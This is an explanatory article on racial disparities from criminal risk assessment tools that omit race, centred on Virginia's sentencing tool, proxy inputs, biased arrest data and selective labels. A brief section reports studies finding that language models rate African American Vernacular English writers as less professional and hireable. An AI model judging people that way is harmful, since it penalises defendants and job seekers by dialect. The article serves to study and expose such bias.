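# Racial disparities from criminal risk assessments that do not use race

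## How a risk score without race is built and used in court

A criminal risk assessment is a statistical tool that uses facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, to predict whether that person will commit another crime or miss a court date. Courts and prison systems in the United States use these tools at almost every stage of a case. Judges may see a score when setting bail and at sentencing. Probation departments use scores to decide how closely to supervise people, prisons use them to decide where to house inmates, and parole boards consult them before a release. The tools do not use race, but Black defendants often score higher than white defendants, and courts sometimes treat them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges without scores also sentence Black and white defendants differently, so it is hard to tell how much of this the tools cause.

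Sentencing is the most contested use of risk assessment. The economists Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, attribute this to the stakes, since a sentence can take away decades of someone's liberty, and to sentencing having other aims besides confining people who are likely to reoffend. Still, the *Online Appendix* to the published version of their study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it.

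Lawyers usually use limiting retributivism, an idea from the criminologist Norval Morris, to reconcile punishing people for past acts with sentencing them based on forecasts of what they will do. Under this principle, a punishment may not exceed what the offender deserves, but the court may consider risk within that limit. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on Virginia's judges in the journal *Judicature*, places most sentencing tools in this tradition. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, would similarly let judges give unusually low-risk offenders a community sanction or a shorter term than the guidelines indicate.

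### How developers build a score

Developers start with the records of people who have already been through the courts. These records show what was known about each person at the time of the decision and whether that person later got into trouble again. Developers then search for facts associated with the bad outcome. *Assessing Risk* calls a fact a "risk factor" if it correlates with the outcome and comes before it, whether or not it causes the outcome.

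The outcome a risk score predicts depends on the court decision it informs. A bail tool typically predicts missed court dates or a new arrest before trial, while a sentencing tool predicts rearrest or reconviction over several years.

Almost all the tools in use at the time of Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 study were weighted checklists. Each risk factor is worth a number of points based on how strongly it correlates with reoffending, and the risk score is the sum, which a person can work out by hand. This simple method seems to lose little accuracy compared with machine learning. Stevenson and Doleac cite 2017 work by Jung and colleagues in which a rule using only age and past failures to appear in court predicted missed court dates about as well as machine-learning models given 64 pieces of information.

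To turn scores into recommendations, a jurisdiction chooses one or more cutoffs that sort defendants into classes, such as low, moderate and high risk, and attaches a recommended action to each class. Statistics can be used to rank defendants, but where to set the cutoffs is a policy choice. The judge or other official almost always has the power to depart from the recommendation.

Some tools are commercial products whose workings the vendor keeps secret. A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis challenged his sentence because he could not examine the basis of the proprietary score the court had used. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016. Virginia publishes its tool, which is one reason researchers know so much about it.

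### Why developers leave race out

Risk scores leave out race partly for legal reasons. A score that added points for being Black would make the state's treatment of a person depend openly on race, which American constitutional law allows only in very narrow circumstances.

Developers also give a statistical reason for leaving out race. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, the state agency behind Virginia's tool, says it removed race from the model in its latest round of modelling because race does not directly measure anything that leads to reoffending. The Commission reasons that race may correlate with reoffending, but that the correlation may only reflect income, education or social position, and that ethnicity complicates the racial categories (white Hispanic and white non-Hispanic, for instance). It says it then readjusted the points to reflect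 the weight of the demographic factors it had omitted, but gives no formula for the adjustment.

The argument is reasonable, but it would also apply to several inputs that tools have used, such as marital status, which is no more a direct cause of theft than race is. Leaving race off the form also does not stop the remaining inputs from correlating with it.

Leaving out race reduced accuracy very little in Virginia. A standard measure of accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip would get 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac estimate an AUC of 0.579 for the tool Virginia used until 2013. They then built another tool with a random forest, a machine-learning method that can pick up interactions between inputs, and gave it exact ages, a much fuller criminal history and the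 defendant's race. All these changes together raised the AUC by only about one hundredth, to 0.591, and the confidence intervals of the two figures overlap.

These numbers are low partly because the tool covers only people convicted of fairly minor nonviolent felonies. It never gets the easy comparisons that make other tools look better, such as a teenager against a 70-year-old leaving prison after four decades.

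### Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders

Virginia took up risk assessment to save prison space. In 1994 the legislature passed a "truth-in-sentencing" reform that abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. These changes would increase the prison population, so the state set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. It told the newly created Sentencing Commission to find out whether a statistical tool could identify the 25 percent who posed the lowest risk.

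The Commission had an instrument by 1996 and began piloting it in 1997. The National Center for State Courts, an outside research body, evaluated the pilot, and the Commission ran its own validation study in 2001. A revised version went statewide on July 1, 2002. Most findings about the tool's effects concern this version, which stayed in use until 2013.

To build it, the Commission drew a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had either received a sentence without confinement or recently left jail or prison. The Commission set out to predict which of them would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. Someone who committed a crime but was never caught therefore counts as a success, as does someone whose charge ended as a misdemeanor.

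Stevenson and Doleac list the inputs of the 2002 version:

- whether the conviction was for a drug offense, larceny or fraud, and whether there were additional offenses
- age and gender
- employment and marital status
- recent arrests or confinement
- prior felony convictions or juvenile adjudications
- prior incarcerations as an adult

Age adds more to the score than a layperson might guess. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been incarcerated as an adult five or more times adds nine. On those two items alone, a 25-year-old who has never been incarcerated is rated a higher risk than a 50-year-old who has been incarcerated five times. Age is among the strongest predictors of crime and weighs heavily in nearly every such tool.

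The Commission then set the low-risk cutoff to capture the 25 percent of defendants with the lowest scores. It chose that share to meet the legislature's target, not because anyone had decided what chance of reconviction was acceptable. The Commission raised the cutoff by three points in July 2004, and the share of defendants below it has since risen far above the target. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports that the tool recommended 49 percent of assessed defendants for an alternative sanction in fiscal year 2025.

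"Low risk" is a relative term here. When the Commission revalidated the tool in 2012, it found that 19 percent of property offenders classed as low risk had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 38 percent of the rest. The gap was wider among drug offenders, at 12 percent and 44 percent.

### From worksheet to sentence

Suppose a defendant in Virginia pleads guilty to felony fraud. The state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommend a range of punishment based on the offense and the defendant's criminal record. In this example, they recommend a prison term with a midpoint of 18 months.

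The risk assessment is used only when the guidelines recommend confinement, because it is meant to divert defendants from confinement. The defendant must also have been convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony, have no current or past violent felony, face no mandatory minimum sentence, and not have sold an ounce or more of cocaine. In fiscal year 2025, only about 40 percent of nonviolent offenders were eligible.

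Under the Code of Virginia (2023), a probation officer fills in the form, or the prosecutor does if the defendant has pleaded guilty and the defendant, the court and the prosecutor all agree. If prosecutors were pushing scores across the cutoff, defendants just below it would probably differ from those just above it, but Stevenson and Doleac found no such differences in race, age, gender, offense or recent record. Skipping the form is a likelier way around the tool. Only about 70 percent of the defendants who looked eligible in their data had a score. Some of the missing scores reflect gaps in the data, but Commission staff told them that the form is often missing when the two sides have already agreed on a sentence.

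Once the points are added up, the preparer records the result on the cover sheet, in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" directly beneath the guidelines range. The preparer ticks the box if the defendant's score is below the cutoff and otherwise leaves it blank. A judge can find the score itself by looking through the worksheets, but it is only a ranking, with no probability of reoffending attached.

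A tick recommends diversion, which in Virginia can include jail. Our fraud defendant faces prison, meaning more than 12 months, so diversion could be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. For someone facing 12 months or less in jail, it means probation or another sanction without confinement. A defendant counted as "diverted" in the statistics may therefore be in jail. In fiscal year 2025, about a third of the alternative sanctions that judges imposed on recommended defendants involved jail in place of prison.

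The judge then decides the sentence. If the box is ticked, the judge can choose from the ordinary guidelines range or a second set of sentences, and both count as complying with the guidelines. Our defendant could get probation or 18 months in prison, and either would comply. If the box is blank, only the ordinary range complies, and a judge who wants to be more lenient has to give a written reason for departing from it.

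Virginia's legislature appoints judges for eight-year terms, and since 2009 it has formally considered their compliance with the sentencing guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them. That gives judges some reason to care about their compliance record, but ignoring a recommendation to divert a defendant to an alternative sanction does not count against it. In fiscal year 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counted 88 percent of assessed cases as concurring with the guidelines, although judges gave an alternative sanction to only about half of the defendants the tool had recommended for one. Defendants have little recourse, because under the Virginia Code's *§ 19.2-298.01. Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines*, failure to follow the guidelines procedure is not a ground for appeal.

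Formally, the tool makes leniency easier for people below the cutoff and doesn't change the rules for anyone else. (Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders instead raises the top of the range for high scorers.) The effect on leniency has weakened since July 2021, because the bottom of the guidelines range now drops to zero if it was three years or less and the judge finds that the defendant accepted responsibility, showed remorse or gave substantial assistance. Larceny defendants who go to jail or prison get about 13 months on average, so in many property cases a judge can now give a lenient sentence and still comply with the guidelines, whatever the risk score.

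Lawyers can already have the score when they negotiate a plea. About 90 percent of guidelines cases in fiscal year 2025 ended in guilty pleas, so the judge is often approving a bargain the lawyers have already reached.

### The 2013 revision and the tool Virginia has now

Between 2010 and 2012 the Commission restudied reoffending among nonviolent felons and concluded that two instruments would predict better than one. The 2013 revision gave larceny and fraud offenders one worksheet and drug offenders another. It also dropped employment and marital status, which critics of risk assessment objected to most because neither has anything to do with guilt. Five factors remained for larceny: age, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the person was under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time of the offense.

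In its 2025 report, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission proposed replacing the larceny and fraud worksheet again because Virginia had raised the value at which theft becomes a felony to $1,000. Many of the felons in the 2012 study would no longer be felons under the new threshold. The Commission needed people who resembled current defendants but whose next three years it could already observe. It therefore matched each defendant from fiscal years 2022 to 2024 to a similar one sentenced between 2015 and 2018, then tracked what happened to the earlier group.

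On the new data, prior felony convictions and legal restraint no longer predicted reconviction reliably, and whether gender had an effect depended on the other factors in the model. The proposal drops all three. It keeps age and prior incarcerations, and adds prior felony convictions for crimes against a person and any arrest in the past 12 months. Defendants under 21 get the most points, followed by those with ten or more prior incarcerations. The 2002 version also counted recent arrests.

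Accuracy improves slightly, with the AUC rising from 0.68 to 0.70 and the share of correct predictions from 77.4 to 77.9 percent. These AUCs are not comparable with the 0.579 above, because they come from a different group of offenders and from the Commission's statistical models, which also included the judicial circuit. The new cutoff would probably matter more to defendants. Under the 2013 worksheet, the share of larceny and fraud offenders recommended for an alternative had gradually risen to 42 percent. The new cutoff would lower it to about 27 percent, close to the goal set in 1994.

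The Code of Virginia's *§ 17.1-806. Sentencing guidelines modifications; effective date* provides that changes in the annual report take effect on the following July 1 unless another law sets a different rule. The new larceny and fraud worksheet was therefore due to take effect on July 1, 2026. The proposal did not change the drug worksheet from 2013. Drug cases accounted for 3,111 of the 4,225 cases assessed with the tool in fiscal year 2025.

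### Score gap, override gap and net effect

Black and white defendants can differ at several stages of this process, and people arguing about risk assessment often mistake a finding about one stage for a finding about another.

The *score gap* is the difference between Black and white defendants in risk scores, or in the share who fall below the low-risk cutoff. The gap is already set when a judge first sees the completed worksheet.

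An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, toward either leniency or severity. An *override gap* arises after scoring if judges override more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This gap can exist even where the scores show no racial difference.

The *net effect of adoption* is the change in the racial gap in outcomes from introducing the tool, compared with judges deciding on their own. Stevenson and Doleac stress that higher scores for Black defendants are not enough to determine this effect. It depends on how heavily judges already weighed the same facts, or race itself, before they had a score, and on whether they interpret the same score differently for different people.

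Evidence for the score gap, the override gap or the net effect is not evidence for the other two, because each involves a different comparison. The score gap is the difference between the scores each group receives on the worksheet. The override gap is measured among people with the same score. The net effect is measured by comparing courts that have the tool with courts that do not.

In a hypothetical group of 100 Black and 100 white defendants, 40 Black and 50 white defendants fall below the cutoff, all with the same score. Judges divert 16 of the 40 and 25 of the 50, and nobody else. The score gap is ten percentage points, and so is the override gap, since judges divert 40 percent of the Black defendants below the cutoff and 50 percent of the white defendants. Overall, white defendants are nine points more likely to be diverted. If judges had diverted 12 Black and 24 white defendants before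 the tool arrived, adopting it narrowed the racial gap from twelve points to nine, but if they had diverted 20 and 25, it widened the gap from five points to nine. It is impossible to tell which happened from the scores and judges' current decisions alone.

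## How other inputs carry race into the score

In a tool that adds up points, the racial gap in scores comes entirely from the inputs. Anyone with the worksheet and a breakdown of the defendants by race can calculate how much each input contributes to the gap.

A group's average score is the points for each input times the share of the group that gets them, added up over all the inputs. Subtracting the white average from the Black average gives:

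*Gap in average scores = sum over all inputs of [points × (share of Black defendants with the input − share of white defendants with the input)]*

An input widens the gap only if it adds points and is more common among Black defendants. The table below applies the formula to an imaginary tool with four inputs, using invented figures.

| Input | Points | Black defendants with it | White defendants with it | Contribution to the gap |
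|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 12 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Prior incarceration | 8 | 50% | 35% | +1.2 |
| Unemployed | 5 | 40% | 30% | +0.5 |
| Convicted of larceny | 4 | 25% | 35% | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | +1.3 |

Black defendants average 11.8 points here and white defendants 10.5. Prior incarceration produces most of this gap, and the larceny item narrows it a little. Youth is worth the most points but doesn't contribute to the gap, because it is equally common in both groups.

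The formula gives the gap in average scores, but the tool's recommendation depends on whether a defendant's score is below a cutoff. Suppose that within each group the four facts are unrelated to one another. If the tool recommends leniency for scores below 10, about 44 percent of Black defendants and 49 percent of white defendants qualify, a gap of five percentage points. Lowering the cutoff to 5 without changing anyone's score widens the gap to nine points, with 18 percent of Black defendants and 27 percent of white defendants qualifying.

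### The score gap in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac measured the racial gap in risk scores among Virginia defendants who had a score and whose guidelines recommended prison. White defendants were 11 percentage points, or 26 percent, more likely to be low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. This implies that roughly 53 percent of white defendants and 42 percent of Black defendants were low risk. The gap appeared at every recommended sentence length and was largest for long sentences. The age gap was larger than the racial gap, with defendants aged 23 or over 15 percentage points more likely to be low risk than younger ones.

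The guidelines already take the offense and the criminal record into account, so among people with the same recommended sentence, the 11 points are what the risk assessment adds. Stevenson and Doleac compare the guidelines to instructions from the state to the judge, and the risk assessment to an amendment to them that is unfavorable to Black and young defendants.

They then asked which inputs produced the gap. One method adds the inputs to a regression one at a time and measures how much of the raw difference in scores between Black and white defendants disappears at each step, but the results depend on the order in which the inputs are added. If people with prior incarcerations are also more likely to be unemployed, whichever of those two inputs is added first gets credit for the overlap.

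Stevenson and Doleac instead used Gelbach's 2016 decomposition, which includes all the inputs at once. Each input's contribution is its weight in the full regression times the racial difference in that input. Virginia's score is an exact sum of points, so each input's weight is its points on the worksheet. The decomposition is then the same as the formula above, except that it measures the racial differences among defendants with the same recommended sentence.

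Prior incarceration contributed most to the gap, followed by employment, gender and marital status. The results were similar without the adjustment for the recommended sentence.

Gender is on this list even though Black people are no more likely than white people to be men, because the formula uses the makeup of the defendants who get a score, not of the general population. These tools usually give men more points than women. When they do, gender widens the gap if men make up a larger share of the Black defendants than of the white ones. Age, by contrast, accounts for some of the highest point values on Virginia's worksheet but isn't among the top four contributors, so the two groups of defendants were probably fairly similar in age.

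### Employment and marital status

Two of the four largest contributors, employment and marital status, are the inputs critics object to most, because they have nothing to do with guilt. The best-known critic, the legal scholar Sonja Starr, argues in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014) that basing sentences on demographic and socioeconomic variables violates the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Starr also thinks that less discriminatory tools would probably predict about as well. In the New York Times article *Sentencing, by the Numbers*, Starr predicted that risk assessment would worsen racial disparities because so many of the variables correlate with race.

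Skeem and Lowenkamp reply in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016) that this confuses blame with risk. Someone who left high school early is no more blameworthy for a theft than a graduate, but is more likely to reoffend, and a court may want to know both. They add that employment is partly within a person's control. Among high-risk people under federal supervision, 79 percent were unemployed at their first assessment and 49 percent at their second.

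I would not put much weight on those last figures.

They cover people who were selected because their first assessment was bad, and some of these people would have found work anyway. A defendant also has little time to find a steady job before sentencing.

Virginia dropped both inputs in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities, incarceration rates, sentence lengths or reoffending changed afterward. They report this in a footnote, without the estimates, so it is unclear how large a change they could have missed.

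The null result also concerns sentences, and the score gap could have narrowed considerably without changing them much. In the tool's early years, falling just below the cutoff lowered a defendant's chance of incarceration by about six percentage points. At that rate, if dropping the two inputs had cut the score gap by five percentage points, the racial gap in incarceration would have shrunk by only about 0.3 points. Stevenson and Doleac's estimates of the original tool's effect on that gap have standard errors of more than one point, so a change this small would be too small to detect.

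The score gap may also have barely changed. The 2013 revision split the tool in two and recalculated the points. When developers remove an input and refit a model, correlated inputs tend to take on some of its weight. For instance, if unemployed defendants are more likely to have a prior incarceration, removing employment makes prior incarceration look more predictive, so it may earn more points. Some of the racial difference in scores that came from employment would then come from criminal record.

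### Two meanings of "proxy"

Critics often call inputs like these proxies for race. The term can broadly mean any input correlated with race, which can therefore carry racial differences into the score, or more narrowly an input that predicts reoffending only because it is correlated with race.

In an invented example of the narrow kind, 40 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants in a town reoffend, regardless of where they live. Three quarters of defendants from the east side are Black, compared with one quarter from the west side, so the reoffending rate is 35 percent on the east side and 25 percent on the west side. A developer who leaves out race will find that address predicts reoffending and add points to the risk scores of people who live on the east side. But within each race, defendants from the east side are no more likely to reoffend than those from the west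 side. The points amount to a penalty for race that also falls on white defendants from the east side.

Suppose instead that 40 percent of defendants with a prior incarceration reoffend and 20 percent of those without one, whatever their race. Three quarters of Black defendants and one quarter of white defendants have a prior incarceration. Black defendants again reoffend more often overall, at 35 percent against 25 percent. But this time prior incarceration separates higher-risk from lower-risk people within each race, and knowing a defendant's race does not improve the prediction once the developer knows whether the defendant was previously incarcerated.

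Developers can tell these cases apart by adding race to the model as a test, even if they don't plan to keep it. In the first town, the weight on address falls to zero, because race explains everything that address seemed to explain. In the second, the weight on prior incarceration does not change, and race gets a weight of zero. Most real inputs are probably somewhere in between. Their weight shrinks when race is added, and the part that disappears was standing in for race. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) similarly distinguish the direct effects of using race from the proxy effects of using its correlates.

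The test depends on how the weights change, and the change in accuracy is a poor substitute. As the previous section described, a model that added race and many other inputs was barely more accurate than Virginia's tool. Race may add little once the other inputs are known. But accuracy would also barely improve if some of those inputs stood in for race almost perfectly.

Both kinds of input widen the score gap, and the formula gives the same answer for either, but the gap means something different in each case. In the first town, adding points for address treats people differently for no reason except race. Points for prior incarceration in the second town reflect a real difference in risk, at least if the records of reoffending are accurate.

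### Is criminal history a proxy for race?

The longest-running argument over proxies concerns criminal history. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt opposes using risk scores to shrink the prison population, an approach many reformers favor, and would rather send fewer people to prison in the first place. *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (Harcourt, 2010) argues that risk now means little more than prior criminal history, which "has become a proxy for race". Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010) summarizes the worry that early release based on risk would disproportionately benefit white inmates and leave a prison population with a larger racial imbalance. In a later article with the same title as his first, Harcourt (2015) adds that prediction tools are likely to have a "ratchet effect" on people in the higher-risk groups, harming their prospects in work,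 education and family life.

Starr and Harcourt both criticize risk assessment, but they disagree about criminal history. According to Skeem and Lowenkamp, Starr accepts it as a legitimate basis for a sentence and objects to the socioeconomic variables, while Harcourt objects to its use in both risk scores and ordinary sentencing guidelines.

Skeem and Lowenkamp tested Harcourt's claim on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what services to offer them. It is not a sentencing tool, and Lowenkamp, who worked for the federal courts office that developed it, advises against using it as one without further research. The PCRA has 15 items worth up to 18 points in total. Half of the points are for criminal history, and the rest are for employment and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes.

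The researchers matched Black offenders to white offenders of the same age, sex and type of offense, which narrowed the pool from 48,475 people to 33,074. They then checked arrest records for at least a year, and for almost three years on average. They focused on arrests for violent crimes, reasoning that police have less discretion over these than over, say, drug arrests.

The Black offenders averaged 7.4 points and the white offenders 6.2. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the difference, and employment and education for another 28 percent. The other three categories contributed very little.

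Matching helps isolate race from age and sex, but it makes the score gap smaller than the one officials see. In the unmatched pool, the gap was 1.9 points rather than 1.1, and criminal history accounted for 73 percent of it. Some of that share reflects age, because the PCRA counts youth as part of criminal history and the Black offenders in the pool were younger. Matching on sex also rules out any contribution from gender, which was the third-largest in Virginia.

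To decide whether criminal history was a proxy for race, Skeem and Lowenkamp used criteria that Kraemer and colleagues published in 2001. Under these criteria, it is a proxy only if race alone predicts reoffending better than criminal history alone or the two together. Criminal history did not meet this definition, because its correlation with a later violent arrest was 0.21, while the correlation for race was only 0.05. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that criminal history is instead a *mediator*, meaning that it is correlated with race and explains much of the relationship between race and later arrests. They estimated that it accounted for 76 percent of the association between race and violent arrest, but they caution that associations like these cannot establish cause and effect.

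This is good evidence against the narrow version of Harcourt's claim. Criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for Black and white offenders, which it could not do if it were only a stand-in for race. But the proxy test is easy to pass, because race on its own is a weak predictor. Most useful risk factors will predict better than race does, even if part of their weight comes from standing in for race.

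The PCRA figures support the broad version of the claim. If two thirds of the score gap comes from criminal history, criminal history is the main way racial differences enter that score. Skeem and Lowenkamp accept this, and write that relying heavily on criminal history at sentencing will add more to disparities in incarceration than relying on other strong predictors less closely tied to race.

Harcourt's other premise, that risk has come to mean just criminal history, looks overstated. The PCRA's other categories improved predictions of violent arrest even after the researchers accounted for criminal history. Age also weighs heavily in Virginia's score.

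Skeem and Lowenkamp also point out that sentencing guidelines already use criminal history. This is less reassuring in Virginia, where the risk score is used in addition to the guidelines. Prior incarceration was the largest contributor to the score gap even among defendants with the same recommended sentence. A long record can therefore count against a defendant twice, first by raising the recommended sentence and then by making the tool less likely to recommend an alternative.

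The racial gap in criminal history scores also depends on what a tool counts. On the PCRA, the gap was 0.34 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a review of 21 studies that found a gap of only 0.06 on another criminal history scale, which also predicted reoffending well. The criminal history scores in four jurisdictions' sentencing guidelines had gaps of 0.19 to 0.29. Of the PCRA items the researchers compared, the number of prior arrests had the largest gap, at 0.41.

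The inputs do not capture every racial difference in later arrests. In the unmatched federal pool, white offenders had about 26 percent lower odds of a violent arrest than Black offenders with the same PCRA score. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar test on data from COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk assessment. At first, people in the same risk group showed no detectable racial difference in reoffending. After about nine months, a difference appeared in the low-risk group, and it remained when the analysis used finer divisions of the score. The study suggests that housing, employment and social support after the assessment may be responsible.

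### Race in written case files

Analysts can list every input to a checklist and calculate its contribution. This is much harder when a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads a case file, because text can reveal race in many ways without stating it.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) measures how much police reports reveal about a person's race. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from reports with race, names and skin color removed. The researchers took 1,445 reports from 36 states, had a language model rate the possible racial cues in each one, and used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. Within a county, the full set of cues gave an AUC of 0.82. Without the cues that California's law covers, the AUC was still 0.70. It fell to 0.63 when the researchers also left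 out locations and further physical details, such as hairstyle. A baseline that used little more than the alleged offense and the county's demographics had an AUC of 0.53. Prosecutors may be better or worse than a statistical model at inferring race from these reports.

Recent experiments show that language models also respond to such cues, though in judgments about ordinary people rather than defendants. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and asked yes-or-no questions about each. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the AAVE text professional and 31 points less likely to call its writer hireable. Sixteen of the 19 also rated the AAVE writer as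 less self-disciplined. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found bias against African American English, which grew when the prompt named the dialect.

When Törnberg changed only the person's name in a text, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly *more* hireable than people with typically white names. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained models against the kind of bias that is easiest to check for. If so, a court that tested a model only by swapping names in a case file could miss a penalty for dialect that is much larger than the effect of names.

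## How arrest and conviction data shape what the score predicts

Developers of a risk score need an outcome to predict as well as inputs. No one has a complete record of the crimes people commit, so developers use recorded events, usually a new arrest or, in Virginia, a new felony conviction. Data on missed court dates depend less on the police, because courts record them directly.

Most crimes never appear in arrest or conviction records. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims said they had reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) cites FBI figures showing that arrests cleared 46 percent of violent offenses and 18 percent of property offenses known to police in 2017. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than one in five violent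 crimes leads to an arrest, though the two sources don't count quite the same crimes.

Missing crimes create a racial gap only when the chance of getting caught differs between groups. If police caught the same fraction of offenders everywhere, every recorded rate would be too low by the same factor, and a tool could still rank people correctly.

### How unequal policing gets past a validation study

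In a hypothetical city, every defendant has a 50 percent chance of committing a drug offense in the next two years. Police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in heavily patrolled districts and 20 percent of those elsewhere. Three quarters of Black defendants and one quarter of white defendants live in the heavily patrolled districts. To simplify the arithmetic, we can assume that patrols have been uneven for so long that every defendant from those districts already has a drug arrest and no other defendant does.

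A developer who studies this city's records finds that police rearrest 30 percent of people with a prior drug arrest and arrest 10 percent of the others. A prior drug arrest looks like a strong risk factor, so the developer gives it points. The tool then classes 75 percent of Black defendants and 25 percent of white defendants as high risk. Over the next two years, police arrest 25 percent of the Black defendants and 15 percent of the white defendants, as the tool predicted.

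Everyone in the city was equally likely to offend, so the whole score gap comes from the patrols. An outside researcher who validates the tool will still find nothing wrong, because police arrested 30 percent of high-risk defendants and 10 percent of low-risk defendants, whatever their race. The tool therefore satisfies *calibration*, a standard test for racial bias that requires people of different races with the same score to reoffend at the same rate. The researcher misses the effect of the patrols because the same patrols produced both the prior arrests in the score and the later arrests used to check it.

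Convictions have the same weakness, because they depend on what prosecutors charge and which pleas they accept. Suppose prosecutors in one county charge thefts as felonies whenever they can, while those in the next usually settle for misdemeanors. Virginia's tool uses prior felony convictions as an input and a new felony conviction as the outcome, so the first county's defendants would look riskier on both measures.

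Validation results are wrong in a different way if police are harsher toward Black people than toward white people with the same record. Police would then rearrest more of the Black defendants at each score, and the tool would appear to underestimate their risk. A developer who raised their scores to correct this would make the distortion worse, as Fogliato and colleagues also point out. This is one reason to be careful with the federal data in the previous section, where white offenders had lower odds of a violent arrest than Black offenders with the same score. That gap could come from a difference in offending or in the chance of arrest.

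### Drug arrests and violent arrests

Real cities resemble the imaginary one more closely for some crimes than for others. People who buy drugs have no reason to call the police, so drug arrests depend heavily on where officers look. According to Mayson, Black and white people use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often, and drug arrests overall seem to follow the same pattern.

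Some researchers have compared arrests with the offenses people report committing. Mayson cites a 2007 study by Huizinga and colleagues, which followed young people in three cities and found large racial differences in police contact even after accounting for self-reported offending. Mayson also cites a 2016 study by Gase and colleagues, in which the racial makeup of the neighborhood explained racial differences in arrest, but differences in delinquent behavior did not. Self-reports are imperfect too, since people may hide or forget their crimes. Still, the neighborhood result is what one would expect if patrols cause the gap in arrests.

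Most of the cases Virginia assesses are drug cases, but Virginia's tool predicts felony convictions, so minor possession arrests probably matter less than they would in a tool that predicts any arrest.

Violent crime usually has a victim who can report it and describe the offender. In national surveys, victims' descriptions of violent offenders roughly match the racial makeup of the people police arrest for violent crime. Many researchers therefore treat arrest for violent crime as the least biased outcome available.

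Fogliato and colleagues tested this assumption on police records of about 3.5 million violent offenses in 16 states, including Virginia, from 2007 to 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of offenses that led to an arrest.

| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
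| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

The gap runs the opposite way from the one in drug arrests, and much of it comes from where the offenses occurred. In Memphis, only 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Police in each place arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They cannot separate these explanations from differences in how agencies record crime using their data.

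A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to underestimate how often people in Memphis commit new assaults, and so would probably underestimate the violence of Black defendants relative to white ones. But police do not necessarily go easier on Black suspects. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Lantz and Wenger on crimes that Black and white people committed together, in which police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. Because that comparison holds the incident and the police department fixed, it is better evidence of how officers treat individuals than the statewide rates are, though the statewide rates are more informative about what ends up in a tool's training data.

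Those rates cover only crimes the police know about. People are generally more likely to report violent crimes against Black victims, and most violence is between people of the same race, so the police would be more likely to hear about violent crimes by Black offenders. This would offset at least some of the difference in arrest rates.

For a tool that predicts arrest for any offense, drug arrests probably exaggerate the racial difference in offending, while assault and robbery arrests may understate it. The net error depends on the mix of crimes in the data and where the data came from. I don't think anyone can currently estimate it reliably.

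### Outcomes nobody can observe

Even perfect arrest records would not show what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them, because someone in jail before trial cannot miss court or commit a crime in the community. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, call this the "selective labels" problem because the outcome, or label, is missing for the people judges chose to detain.

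Developers cannot safely infer how detained defendants would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants who look similar in the data. Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and record. The judge releases the one whose employer has come to court to vouch for him and detains the one who has just threatened a witness. If the database contains neither fact, the released man's good behavior will make the detained man look safer than he is.

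The selection of defendants for release may also differ by race. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a 2018 study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, which found that among defendants near the borderline between release and detention, Black defendants had lower rearrest rates than white defendants. This suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. If so, released Black defendants would be a more carefully screened group, and their rearrest rates could make Black defendants as a whole look less risky than they are. This would counteract the error from drug patrols, though by an unknown amount.

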